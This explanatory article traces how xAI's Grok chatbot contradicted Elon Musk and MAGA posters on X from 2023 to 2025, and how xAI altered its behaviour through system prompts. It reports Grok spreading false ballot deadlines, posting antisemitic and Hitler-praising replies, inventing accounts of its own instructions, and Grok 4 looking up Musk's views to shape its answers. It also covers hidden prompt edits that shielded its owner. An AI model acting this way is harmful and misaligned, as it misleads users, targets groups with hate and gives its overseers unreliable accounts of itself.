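# Grok's viral fact-checks of Elon Musk and MAGA posters

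## How Grok answers on X, and its first viral replies about Musk (2023 to February 2025)

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that is now part of SpaceX. xAI released it in November 2023 on X, the social network Musk had bought a year earlier, when it was called Twitter. From November 2024, and most visibly in spring 2025, X users shared replies in which Grok contradicted Musk and the committed supporters of Donald Trump, known as MAGA after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". Some users took the replies as proof that Musk no longer controlled Grok, others as proof that it leaned to the left. But a true reply can still come from a system that treats Republicans and Democrats differently, and a chatbot can criticize its owner without being independent of him, since he can have it changed the next day.

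### How Grok produces an answer

Grok runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its tendencies come first from training, which sets the model's internal parameters. X, in its help page on Grok, describes training on public data and on data sets curated by human reviewers called "AI Tutors". xAI (2025) explains in its answers to users' questions that the finished model does not look anything up in that material. The model instead retains learned associations, which xAI warns may include "positive or negative views of politicians".

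The system prompt is a set of written instructions that xAI places before every conversation, and the model processes it along with the user's question. xAI can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, which makes it the quickest way to change Grok's behaviour. The instructions influence Grok's answers but do not erase what it learned in training.

Grok can also search public X posts and the web and use the results in its answer, a step known as retrieval. The model determines whether a question needs a search. At the launch, Musk called the live access to X "a massive advantage over other models", Fortune (2023) reported. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism asked Grok 2, the 2024 version, about the German elections and found that it cited mostly official websites and mainstream, nonpartisan news organisations. Columbia Journalism Review's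 *On Musk, Grok, and the Press* summarised her work in February 2025. A search for Musk and misinformation will therefore tend to return newspaper coverage of Musk.

Grok's answers also depend on chance. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks at random from the likely ones instead of always taking the most likely. One different word early on can change the rest of the answer. Answers also vary with the phrasing of the question, the search results at the time and X's optional personalisation. In February 2025 Musk posted a screenshot in which Grok 3 called the technology news outlet The Information "garbage". According to Columbia Journalism Review, NBC News ran follow-up tests in which Grok repeatedly described it as a "well-regarded tech news outlet". A screenshot of a Grok reply shows that Grok can give that answer, but not how often it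 does.

### The "anti-woke" chatbot and its first critics

Musk presented Grok as edgy and "anti-woke", the opposite of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which he accused of liberal bias. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that his chatbot would be "a maximum truth-seeking AI". Conservatives were disappointed within days of Grok's opening to paying subscribers on 8 December 2023. Know Your Meme's *Conservatives Are Worrying That Elon Musk's 'Grok AI' Has 'Gone Woke'* (2023) traced the first alarm to a user who asked Grok whether trans women are real women and got a plain "yes".

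Oremus collected later complaints for the Washington Post in *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*. An anti-vaccine influencer had asked Grok why vaccines cause autism, and it replied that they do not. The psychologist Jordan Peterson judged Grok "near as woke" as ChatGPT. The newspaper put the questions to Grok again and got the same responses, so they were not flukes. The vaccine answer was correct, though it annoyed part of the right. A fact-check cannot settle the answer about trans women, because it depends on how one defines the words.

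Musk blamed the training data, saying the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense". David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand who gives chatbots political orientation tests, also pointed to the training data. Grok's results were broadly similar to ChatGPT's, and he thought both models had probably learned from similar internet text. Musk objected that one of Rozado's charts exaggerated the lean, and Rozado agreed that it put Grok further left than other tests did. Musk still promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral", almost a year before anyone celebrated Grok for defying him.

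### False ballot deadlines, then Gary Koepnick's questions

The first official complaint about Grok and misinformation concerned a false claim by Grok itself. Within hours of President Joe Biden's withdrawal from the election on 21 July 2024, Grok said that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states, when parties in all nine could still change their candidates. The secretaries of state of Minnesota, Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington sent Musk a letter on 5 August, which the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) published. They wrote that only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but that other people's posts had spread the false list to millions, and that Grok kept repeating it until 31 July. The Decoder (2024) reported in August that X had responded by having Grok direct users with election questions to Vote.gov.

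In November, a week after the election, an X user named Gary Koepnick asked Grok who spreads the most misinformation on the platform. The @grok reply bot, which answers in public when a user tags it, did not exist until March 2025, so Koepnick shared the exchange in a post. *Even Musk's Grok knows* (Musto, 2024) gave the fullest account. According to the reply, "various analyses, social media sentiment, and reports" identified Musk as "one of the most significant spreaders of misinformation on X". The reply cited his reach, his posts on politics and Covid, and his changes to content moderation. It also included the caveats that "misinformation" can be a subjective term and that the problem goes "beyond any single individual's actions". Late in the answer, according to *Elon Musk's AI turns on him* (Morris, 2024), Grok added that many other actors and bots spread falsehoods too.

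In a second, leading question, Koepnick asked Grok whether "Elon Musk spread misinformation to billions of people" (Tangermann, *Elon Musk's Grok AI Blasts Elon Musk as Huge Spreader of Misinformation*). This time the answer began with "Yes" and went on to mention "substantial evidence". The phrase about billions of people, which many readers found striking, came from Koepnick's question.

News coverage omitted much of this. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Own AI, Grok, Admits He Has Shared Misinformation Online* (2024) merged the two exchanges, so Grok appeared to have answered "Yes" when asked whether Musk spreads the *most* misinformation. International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Own AI Chatbot Claims He Spreads 'The Most Disinformation'* turned "one of the most significant" into a superlative inside quotation marks. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Own AI Grok Accuses Him Of Spreading ‘Election-Related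 Misinformation’* reported almost 7 million views for Koepnick's post and also omitted the reservations. Some users joked that Grok had become woke, and others wondered how long Musk would keep it running. That same week, Musk was advising his followers to use Grok for "up-to-date info".

### Does Musk spread the most misinformation on X?

Because Grok had invented ballot deadlines in July, its November claim about Musk and misinformation needs outside evidence. Grok's second answer listed CBS News, the CNN journalist Zachary Cohen and the magazine Mother Jones, among others. Such lists need checking, because Grok 3 found the right article only 21 percent of the time when Columbia Journalism Review gave it quotations from 200 news articles. Still, the outlets on the list had published relevant work, some of which traces back to one organisation.

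Mother Jones' *Election Disinformation From Elon Musk Is Drawing Billions of Views on X* reported a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against false and hateful content online: 50 misleading election posts by Musk from January to July 2024, with 1.2 billion views. The Center's updated count, *Musk’s Political Posts* (2024), which CNN's Marshall Cohen covered that autumn, is the source of the figure reported around the world. It found 87 posts between 1 January and 23 October that promoted election claims fact-checkers had rated false or misleading. Together they had about 2.1 billion views, and none carried a Community Note, a correction that X's volunteers can write and rate for display under a post.

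In 66 of the 87 posts, which had nearly 1.3 billion views, Musk asserted that Democrats were "importing voters", that is, letting in migrants who would vote for them. Fact-checkers answer that naturalisation takes years and that nobody can know how new citizens will vote. Another 19 posts cast doubt on mail-in ballots and voting machines. Some of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's examples are predictions, such as a nationwide ban on voter ID if the Democrats won. A fact-checker could call that baseless, but could hardly show in October that it was false. The report describes in detail how researchers found Musk's political posts, but gives much less detail on how they picked the 87 (a footnote gives the number as 89). The Center is also not a neutral party in Musk's affairs, since he had sued it the year before (Jones, 2023, *The anti-hate group that Elon Musk sued released a new report*).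 X did not contest the numbers in its reply, which the Cyprus Mail (2024) printed in a Reuters story. A spokesperson praised Community Notes as more effective than warning labels, though none of the 87 posts had a note.

The two billion figure also counts views, not people. The posts averaged roughly 24 million views each, and many of the same users must have seen many of them. The count therefore doesn't support Koepnick's phrase "billions of people", which Grok agreed with.

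Other groups reached similar conclusions. CBS News checked Musk's posts on election security and found that 55 percent contained misleading or false statements or amplified posts that did. Digital Watch's *Musk criticised that nearly a third of his posts on X spreads* reports that the New York Times reviewed 171 posts from five days and found nearly a third false, misleading or lacking context. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, reviewed two weeks of posts in October and found misleading or inaccurate content on most days. Salon (2024) reported that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, matched Musk's posts with at least 17 false narratives in its database. These samples are short or limited to one subject, and all come from an election campaign, so none gives a rate for all of Musk's posts, but all show that he often misled a very large audience.

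None of these studies compared Musk with everyone else on X, as the word "most" requires. By number of falsehoods, the closest thing to a ranking suggests he is not first. Dexerto's *Twitter/X leaderboard exposes biggest Community Notes offenders* reported that an independent leaderboard of Community Notes per account had Musk in 27th place, with 60 notes, around the start of 2024. Social Media Today observed that several accounts he regularly interacts with ranked higher. The leaderboard is a poor measure because it misses every false post that never gets a note, including the Center's 87, but it is enough to make "Musk posts the most falsehoods" doubtful.

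If "most" means that his falsehoods reach more people than anyone else's, Musk is the most likely candidate. He has the most followers on X, and the Center cites a Wall Street Journal test in which new users with non-political interests saw his posts at the top of their feeds more often than any other user's. But none of these studies added up the views of other accounts' false posts, so Grok's original wording, "one of the most significant spreaders", fits the evidence better than the stronger wording in headlines.

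### The instruction to ignore sources

xAI released Grok 3 in the week of 17 February 2025, again as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. Linus Ekenstam, a technology entrepreneur, asked it for the biggest disinformation spreader on X and got two words back: "Elon Musk." TheWrap's *Grok Response* repeated the question from its own account with the same result, then asked whether Musk was not Grok's boss. The reply, that Grok was not there "to polish his shoes", went down well with readers. As evidence about Grok's independence it is worth little, because it is a self-report: the model generates text about its own motives in the same way as any other text, in a cheeky style that xAI had designed.

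ForkLog's *Grok Labels Elon Musk as Chief Misinformation Spreader* (2025) linked to the four sources Grok cited on 21 February for one such ranking, which listed Musk first and Trump, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and others after him. Two of them, articles from the Guardian and NPR, date from 2021, before Musk owned the platform, and cover election falsehoods from the Trump camp and vaccine hoaxes. They may support other names on the list, but only the other two sources, Rolling Stone and NewsGuard, could support Musk's first place.

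By 23 February, an X user called Wyatt Walls had posted screenshots of Grok 3's system prompt, and VentureBeat quoted its instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." This told the model to disregard certain search results but did not change its trained parameters, which may be why Walls could still get a profane reply that scolded both men for what they posted.

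Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, confirmed the instruction on X. He wrote that an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed it once users pointed it out. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI was specifically instructed not to say he spread* quotes him as saying that "Elon was not involved at any point." In another post, Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, replied by asking whether people at xAI could really change the prompt without review.

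The line certainly existed, but Babuschkin is the only source for who wrote it and for the claim that Musk didn't know about it. Babuschkin also cited the affair as proof that open prompts work, and users did find the line within days. But The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the same prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was only to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident. A few days earlier, xAI had openly used the system prompt to stop Grok from naming Trump or Musk when users asked who deserved the death penalty. With one sentence, whoever wrote the line about sources changed which evidence Grok was supposed to use about its owner.

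In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reran prompts for Fortune that had earlier led Grok to answer that Musk "spreads lies". Grok now gave a milder answer, that Musk does amplify disinformation but is "not the top dog in some grand disinformation scheme". Grok's answers can vary between runs, so a single rerun can't show whether its instructions had changed. The Decoder had stronger evidence in April, when both Grok 2 and Grok 3 declined to name a biggest spreader of disinformation however it phrased the question.

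## Grok's public replies to MAGA users, and what people took them to prove (March to May 2025)

On 7 March 2025 Musk announced that X users could question Grok by tagging @grok in a reply to any post. heise online reported the launch the same day in *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. Grok answers in the same thread, where others can read both the question and the reply. Free users could tag Grok for about a year, until X limited the feature to paying subscribers, according to Newser's *Musk's New Grok Move Is a 'Sign of Desperation'* (2026).

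People who question Grok under a stranger's post, rather than in a private chat, show everyone in the thread that they may doubt the claim, and Grok's answer becomes part of the argument. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (*Asking Grok*, 2026) studied a random sample of the bot's replies from its first twelve weeks and found that 79.8 percent of requests came in existing threads. The median answer took under three minutes. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (*@GROKSET*, 2026) collected over a million posts from threads with Grok between March and October 2025. They describe users calling on it as an authority in polarised political disputes. One user asked which of three candidates a Nigerian voter should choose, and Grok picked Peter Obi for his "cleaner record".

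### Grok against Musk and Trump's supporters

By March, Grok was contradicting Musk on much more than misinformation. On 21 March, *Musk's AI Says He's Not Telling the Truth* (Goddard, 2025) quoted a Washington Post article that compared the two. The Independent's *Musk claimed his AI chatbot Grok would be 'truth-seeking'* also went through examples. Musk had repeatedly claimed that Democrats "imported" voters, but Grok said there was "no solid evidence" of this. He had also blamed diversity programmes for a shortage of air traffic controllers, but Grok said there was "no clear evidence" that such programmes at the aviation regulator had directly caused it.

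A third case concerned Musk's claim in February that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had just sent $59 million meant for disaster relief to luxury hotels housing migrants. Grok answered that FEMA had not sent the money "directly to luxury hotels", and that the claim misrepresented a shelter programme funded by the border agency. Grok disputed the money's source and destination, but not that FEMA ran a programme to shelter migrants.

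Many of Grok's answers were milder than its reputation suggested. When asked about diversity programmes in general, it replied that some people see progress and others call them "divisive or performative". Shayne Longpre, who leads the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers, told the Post that Grok 3 seemed more inclined than ChatGPT toward "all-sides-ing it".

Grok's answers also varied from one user to the next. When Musk wrote on 25 March that xAI was the only major AI company with "an absolute focus on truth", several people asked Grok whether that was right. International Business Times' *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk For 'Exaggerated' Comments* (2025) quotes one reply that called the claim "partly true but exaggerated", and its headline reflects only that reply. In another reply, Grok wrote that xAI "likely uniquely prioritizes truth in AI" but that Musk had oversimplified.

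### "AI freedom vs. corporate power"

The first of the two best-known replies came on 26 March. Mediaite's *Grok Reveals Elon Musk Has ‘Tried Tweaking My Responses’* recounts the thread. Users had been asking Grok which politicians or writers their posts resembled, and one said they had thought the replies about Musk were photoshopped. Grok answered even though the remark did not tag it. It confirmed that it had labelled Musk the top misinformation spreader on X, despite "xAI's attempts to tweak responses".

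Another user then warned Grok that Musk owned it and "might turn you off". Grok replied that Musk "likely has control over me" and that xAI had "tried tweaking my responses" to stop it from calling him a top misinformation spreader, but that it kept to the evidence. It added that Musk could perhaps turn it off, but that this would "spark a big debate on AI freedom vs. corporate power". eWeek wrote that Grok was "openly defying" its boss. Mediaite attributed the tweaking to Musk himself in its headline, although Grok had named xAI, and Babuschkin had denied that Musk was involved in the one known case.

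### "The smarter you get, the less MAGA likes your answers"

On 1 May, the user @ChaosAgent_42 told Grok that "the smarter you get, the less MAGA likes your answers" and asked why. Grok replied that it aimed for "facts and nuance", which could clash with what some MAGA supporters expected, and gave the examples of "affirming trans rights or debunking vaccine myths". The reply became famous for its next sentence, "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right".

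Know Your Meme's *Woke Grok AI* (2025) recorded over 4 million views for the question and 1.8 million for the reply within a day. The reply had 36,000 likes, while a user's repost of it with the line about appealing to the right and a long burst of laughter got over 150,000. Fewer people repeated the end of the reply, "some see me as biased, others as truth-seeking", which Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Has a Problem* printed in full.

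Many of the reactions were jokes. One user called Grok the first AI "actively and knowingly rebelling against its programmers wishes", and another said Musk had accidentally invented "Leftist Ultron", a reference to the robot villain of the Marvel films. By July people were posting clips from the film *I, Robot* in which Will Smith escapes with a robot, joking that they were rescuing "woke grok" from Musk.

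By then Trump's supporters had been arguing with Grok for weeks. According to Gizmodo, it had contradicted them on tariffs, on the administration's arrest of a sitting federal judge, and on the alleged gang ties of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the administration had illegally deported. Tangermann's *MAGA Angry as Elon Musk’s Grok AI Keeps Explaining Why Their Beliefs* reports that Grok also disputed Trump's claim that petrol was $1.98 a gallon. Grok told one user that the figure "seems inaccurate" and another that it was "likely a lie", though it conceded that intent is hard to prove. The first answer can be tested against a price survey, while the second is a judgement about what Trump knew.

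### Rebel, fact-checker or partisan?

The joke about a rebelling robot had some basis, since xAI evidently did not fully control what Grok wrote. Musk had promised in 2023 to move Grok towards neutrality, and somebody at xAI had told it in February 2025 to ignore certain sources about him, yet it still produced answers that embarrassed him. Imperfect control does not imply that Grok had aims of its own. Musk again blamed the training text when he complained, soon after Grok 3's release, that the "woke mind virus" still affected it: "It's tough to remove, because there is so much woke content on the internet." Longpre told the Post that most companies hesitate to delete large amounts of text before training and prefer to correct the model afterwards. Answers that Musk disliked could therefore persist for a long time before engineers managed to change them.

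Others thought Grok was accurate and its critics had the facts wrong. An X post saying that Grok "keeps accidentally being lib-pilled because it keeps citing actual facts" got over 50,000 likes. The Bloomberg columnist Lee (2025) expressed the same view in a headline, *Elon Musk's Chatbot Can Be 'Non-Woke' Or Truthful, Not Both*. The evidence does favour Grok on imported voters and vaccines. But whether Democrats are better for the economy, as Grok said in March, depends on the period and measure chosen, and "affirming trans rights" is a moral position. A few correct answers also don't show how often Grok is wrong, and later comparisons found that it often disagreed with professional fact-checkers.

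Many conservatives thought Grok's replies showed a left-wing bias. "I'm stupefied at how anti-American it is", one user wrote in a complaint that Tangermann quotes, adding that Grok favoured "the leftists' agendas". Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, made a similar complaint on 23 May. After she professed her Christian faith on X, a user asked Grok whether she was really a Christian. Grok called the matter "subjective" but added that critics, including religious leaders, saw her actions as contrary to Christian values. PinkNews' *Marjorie Taylor Greene argues with AI chatbot* (2025) quotes her answer: "Grok is left leaning and continues to spread fake news and propaganda." She also warned that people who "depend on AI to analyze information" would be lost.

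No fact-check can decide whether someone is really a Christian, as Grok acknowledged, but Grok's supporting details were open to challenge. It had mentioned Greene's "support for conspiracy theories, like QAnon", the belief that Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers. PoliticalArena objected in *An X user on one of Marjorie Taylor Greene’s threads asked Grok* that she had "very publicly rebuked QAnon".

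Musk made the most specific complaint about Grok's sources. On 10 May, @amuse posted an article alleging that George Soros, Bill Gates and the Ford Foundation "hijack federal grants" to spread left-wing ideas. Grok found no evidence for the claim. When someone asked about its sources, it named the foundations' own websites and "reputable news outlets" such as The Atlantic and the BBC. "This is embarrassing," Musk replied, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI or Responsible Chatbot* (2025). He promised that the next version would be more sceptical about "taking a source's own data about itself as being accurate".

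Musk had a point, because Grok had cited a denial by Soros's Open Society Foundations, and a denial from the accused is weak evidence. But the accusation still lacked evidence. @amuse also complained that Grok had supplied a ratio in the article and later called it wrong.

Longpre said that the media outlets and X posts Grok uses, and the weight it gives them, may skew its answers, which is plausible. But examples of Grok correcting conservatives do not establish that its answers are skewed. Testing that would require giving Grok comparable false claims from both parties and checking whether it corrects them equally often.

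### What Grok can know about itself

Musk's rule about sources that describe themselves also applies to Grok. In both of the famous replies, Grok was answering users' questions about itself, not checking an outside claim. Training doesn't give a model a record of who chose its data or why, so Grok had no memory of those decisions to draw on when it wrote that xAI "tried to train me to appeal to the right".

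The system prompt is a partial exception, because Grok can repeat its text. Users found the February instruction this way. But Grok can also make up a prompt. In May it gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci the supposed text of a change to its instructions, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* advised readers not to trust chatbots on such matters, "Grok in particular". xAI had removed the February instruction a month before the reply of 26 March, so Grok probably got the story from news coverage or posts on X.

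Grok could be wrong about even simpler things. On launch day it wrote that users could continue a public conversation without tagging it again, but when heise online tried this, Grok did not respond. In August 2025, X briefly suspended Grok's account, and Grok gave several conflicting explanations, including that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide. Vice quoted Musk as saying that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended".

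The questions also shaped the answers. The user on 1 May assumed that Grok was getting smarter and that MAGA liked it less as a result, and Grok accepted both assumptions without evidence. Fox 5 New York's *AI bot Grok suggests facts ‘clash with some MAGA expectations’* (2025) includes follow-up replies in which Grok's account changed. When asked whether xAI was trying to turn it into a conservative propagandist, Grok said no, because xAI "aims for neutrality". When a user pressed it on "appeal to the right", it said the phrase referred to that push for neutrality. Its original reply had called its answers "neutral takes", but it now wrote that they "often lean left on issues like transgender rights or economics". Conservatives could quote the later reply as a confession, but it is no better evidence than the one liberals were sharing.

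Users could nudge Grok towards an answer with a leading question, but this did not always work. When someone asked why centrists were "so much smarter than leftards", Grok replied that no evidence proved they were.

Grok's replies also drew on news coverage. In early May, after a newspaper had compared it with Musk, Grok wrote that it did not "resist" training and that its design favoured factual accuracy, "as seen in a 2025 Washington Post article". Tangermann reported that reply in an article that also described the chatbot as "practically at war with its creator". Each step made the rebellion look better documented, although no one had learned more about what xAI had done in training.

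The claim that xAI had "tried tweaking my responses" had one documented basis, the February instruction. Babuschkin confirmed that instruction, so the evidence for it does not depend on what Grok wrote. The instruction does not establish the broader claim of 1 May, that Grok was trained to appeal to conservatives. It was a line in a system prompt, not training, and it shielded Musk and Trump from only one accusation. Grok also soon gave a different answer, declining to name a biggest spreader when The Decoder asked in April.

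### What a shared screenshot leaves out

The reply bot made forgeries easier to expose, because readers could look for the original post. They still could not see how many other replies Grok had written, or how many of those nobody had shared.

Bobek and colleagues provide some of that missing background with a random sample of Grok's replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes both famous ones. They also retrieved the posts that had prompted the replies. Dropping deleted posts and other incomplete cases left 169,137 pairs of prompt and reply. A language model then sorted the prompts by purpose, and two research assistants labelled 500 of them as a check. The model's labels matched theirs fairly well but far from perfectly, so the share of prompts for each purpose is approximate.

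Only 17.8 percent of the prompts asked Grok to verify something, with questions such as "is this true?" General questions made up 36.6 percent, while 12.5 percent of the prompts were for debate and 9.9 percent for humour. Just under half of the prompts were in English, and many had nothing to do with American politics.

Hardly anyone saw the typical Grok reply. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. The reply of 1 May got 1.8 million views in a day, about 40,000 times as many. Migliarini and colleagues report an average of almost 39 likes for Grok's posts, against about 55 for human replies. They left out the shortest threads, so their sample differs from the one with a median of zero likes, but a gap this large between average and median would also appear if a few replies got most of the attention.

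A steady supply of embarrassing screenshots proves little, because Grok replied so often that even a rare kind of reply would appear many times. About 64,000 of the pairs that Bobek and colleagues collected, or 38 percent, touched on politics. If only one in a thousand of those replies had humiliated Musk or a Trump supporter, the sample alone would still contain 64 of them, enough for several viral posts a week. If Grok had humiliated just as many Democrats, people who enjoyed seeing Musk and Trump supporters embarrassed would have had little reason to share those replies.

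Bobek and colleagues did not check whether the replies were correct or which party the users favoured, so their data do not show how often Grok sided with each camp. They also caution that the first weeks may reflect experimentation. In their sample, 76.8 percent of users appeared only once. The real share of one-time users must be lower, because a random sample catches only some of a frequent user's requests. People who appeared several times used Grok for debate in 18.6 percent of their prompts, compared with 10.3 percent for the others.

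### Sending Grok to argue

One possible reason to correct people through a chatbot is to avoid some abuse. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 100 replies that disputed false claims about elections, vaccines, immigration and crime, climate change and mass shootings. Users wrote 50 of the corrections in their own words and invoked Grok in the other 50. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 users who wrote their own corrections (72 percent) were personally attacked, compared with none of those who invoked Grok.

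The gap is too large to be chance, but the two groups are not fully comparable. Caramancion counted asking Grok whether a claim was true as a correction, and a question provokes people less than being told they are wrong. The study counted only insults aimed at the user, so a reader who directed their anger at Grok, as Greene did, would not appear in the figures. Each correction also needed at least one reply to enter the sample. Grok itself usually replies to a post that tags it, so some of the 50 may have had no human reply.

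Caramancion acknowledges that the study cannot establish why people invoked Grok, or whether doing so caused the calmer response. Some may have wanted protection, and others may have found Grok quicker than looking up the evidence.

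## How xAI changed Grok's politics, and what the changes did (May 2025 to 2026)

On 14 May 2025, two weeks after writing that xAI had tried to make it appeal to the right, Grok began answering questions about baseball, video games and HBO with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk and Trump had both promoted the idea that white South Africans face a genocide, though there is no good evidence for it. That week, the Trump administration had brought a first group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees.

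### "White genocide"

Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show and asking "is this true?" Grok replied that the claim of white genocide was "highly controversial". Chatbot answers normally vary, but Grok's kept making nearly the same points. Golbeck told the Associated Press that someone had probably "hard-coded" the response and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended (Newsday, 2025). Two computer scientists interviewed by 404 Media suspected the system prompt was the cause, according to Platformer.

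xAI confirmed this on 15 May. In a statement that VentureBeat printed, it blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the reply bot's prompt, which had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI did not name the person. It promised tighter review and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

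The instruction did more to make Grok raise the topic than to dictate what Grok said about it. In the reply about a baseball player's salary, quoted in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Grok called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts consider it "imagined". People noticed the change because the replies were absurdly off topic. If Grok had brought up the subject only when users asked about South Africa, the instruction might have lasted much longer.

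The first prompts on GitHub included the lines: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." In the same few days, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, a figure historians have thoroughly documented. The shared word suggests a connection but does not prove one.

### Musk's complaints and the call for "divisive facts"

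Musk's own interventions became public in June. On 17 June a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok answered that right-wing attacks accounted for most of the deadly incidents, but warned that definitions of political violence vary. In a reply reproduced by Gizmodo, Musk called the answer "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on the problem. Another user asked Grok to check Musk's statement. Grok disagreed with him, citing 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths, in an answer quoted by ZME Science. Several studies support the claim that right-wing violence has killed more people.

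A few days later, Grok linked the conservative X personality catturd2 to right-wing extremism, citing Rolling Stone and Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. According to Futurism, Musk told Grok, "Your sourcing is terrible," and added, "You are being updated this week."

He also announced a much larger project, in which the next model would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and xAI would then retrain Grok on the corrected version. He asked X users to contribute "divisive facts", meaning claims that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Many of the replies were false. Czopek found users asserting that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths, and Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* reported Holocaust denial.

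Retraining would be harder for outsiders to detect than a new prompt. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher whom Musk had dismissed from Twitter, told Axios that changing the training data would be "fairly expensive" but that she would not put it past xAI to try. Axios described two cheaper methods. A company can have people rate the model's answers and train it to produce more of the kind they rate highly, or it can train a smaller model on a larger one's output and add a slant. Either method changes the model's parameters, and nobody can read a political instruction in parameters the way Wyatt Walls read the one about Musk and Trump in the February prompt.

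### "Politically incorrect" claims and MechaHitler

The change users saw in July still came through the prompt. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend the company added instructions for Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI attributed the shift to the new prompt.

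On 8 July an account using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok responded that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept appearing in "extreme leftist activism". When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". It also described rounding people up and sending them to camps as effective, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, temporarily took the bot offline and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness.

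Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Some of the questions did invite an extreme answer, but people had been baiting Grok since March, so compliance alone does not explain why it praised Hitler that week. In a longer account a few days later, xAI said outdated code had made Grok echo the posts it was answering. The company quoted instructions in the code that it blamed, including the line that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, a software developer who follows such prompts closely, could not find that line in the history of the prompts xAI had published, although the company had promised openness less than two months earlier.

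### Grok 4 looks up its owner

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the Hitler posts. This model shows users some of its reasoning, and they soon noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. The Decoder reported such searches for abortion, the First Amendment and immigration. When someone asked for the best type of mango, Grok 4 did not look up Musk.

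Its system prompt did not tell it to do this, but asked for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders" on controversial subjects. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison reprinted, when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. This explanation fits the searches users saw, and it means Musk's views could shape an answer without anyone at xAI asking for it.

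xAI responded with more instructions. Grok's answers now had to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A further line, which Willison (2025) also recorded, told Grok not to trust the web or X about its own identity and behaviour. Grok 4 had been searching for its own surname and finding the MechaHitler jokes.

### The New York Times test

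Most of the evidence so far consists of single replies, which vary by chance. In September 2025 the New York Times published a more systematic test in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, which lets programmers query the model directly. Before the questions, they inserted system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, to recreate how Grok would have answered in May or early July. They examined thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025), so the pattern they found is much less likely to be due to chance.

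By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, the Times wrote in a passage that FlowingData quotes. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative* notes that the first update after the MechaHitler posts moved the answers sharply left, but xAI reversed that a few days later.

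The test included the question about left-wing and right-wing violence that had angered Musk in June. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it said that the data linked the left to "more violent incidents", the opposite of the counts it had given on X three weeks earlier. Most of the shifts in the test were in opinions, where neither direction is more accurate, but here the new prompt changed a factual claim.

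The design isolates the effect of the prompt, because if the model and the questions stay the same, a consistent difference between two sets of answers has to come from the instructions. The reporters also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Much of the public Grok's rightward slant therefore came from text that xAI had written and could remove.

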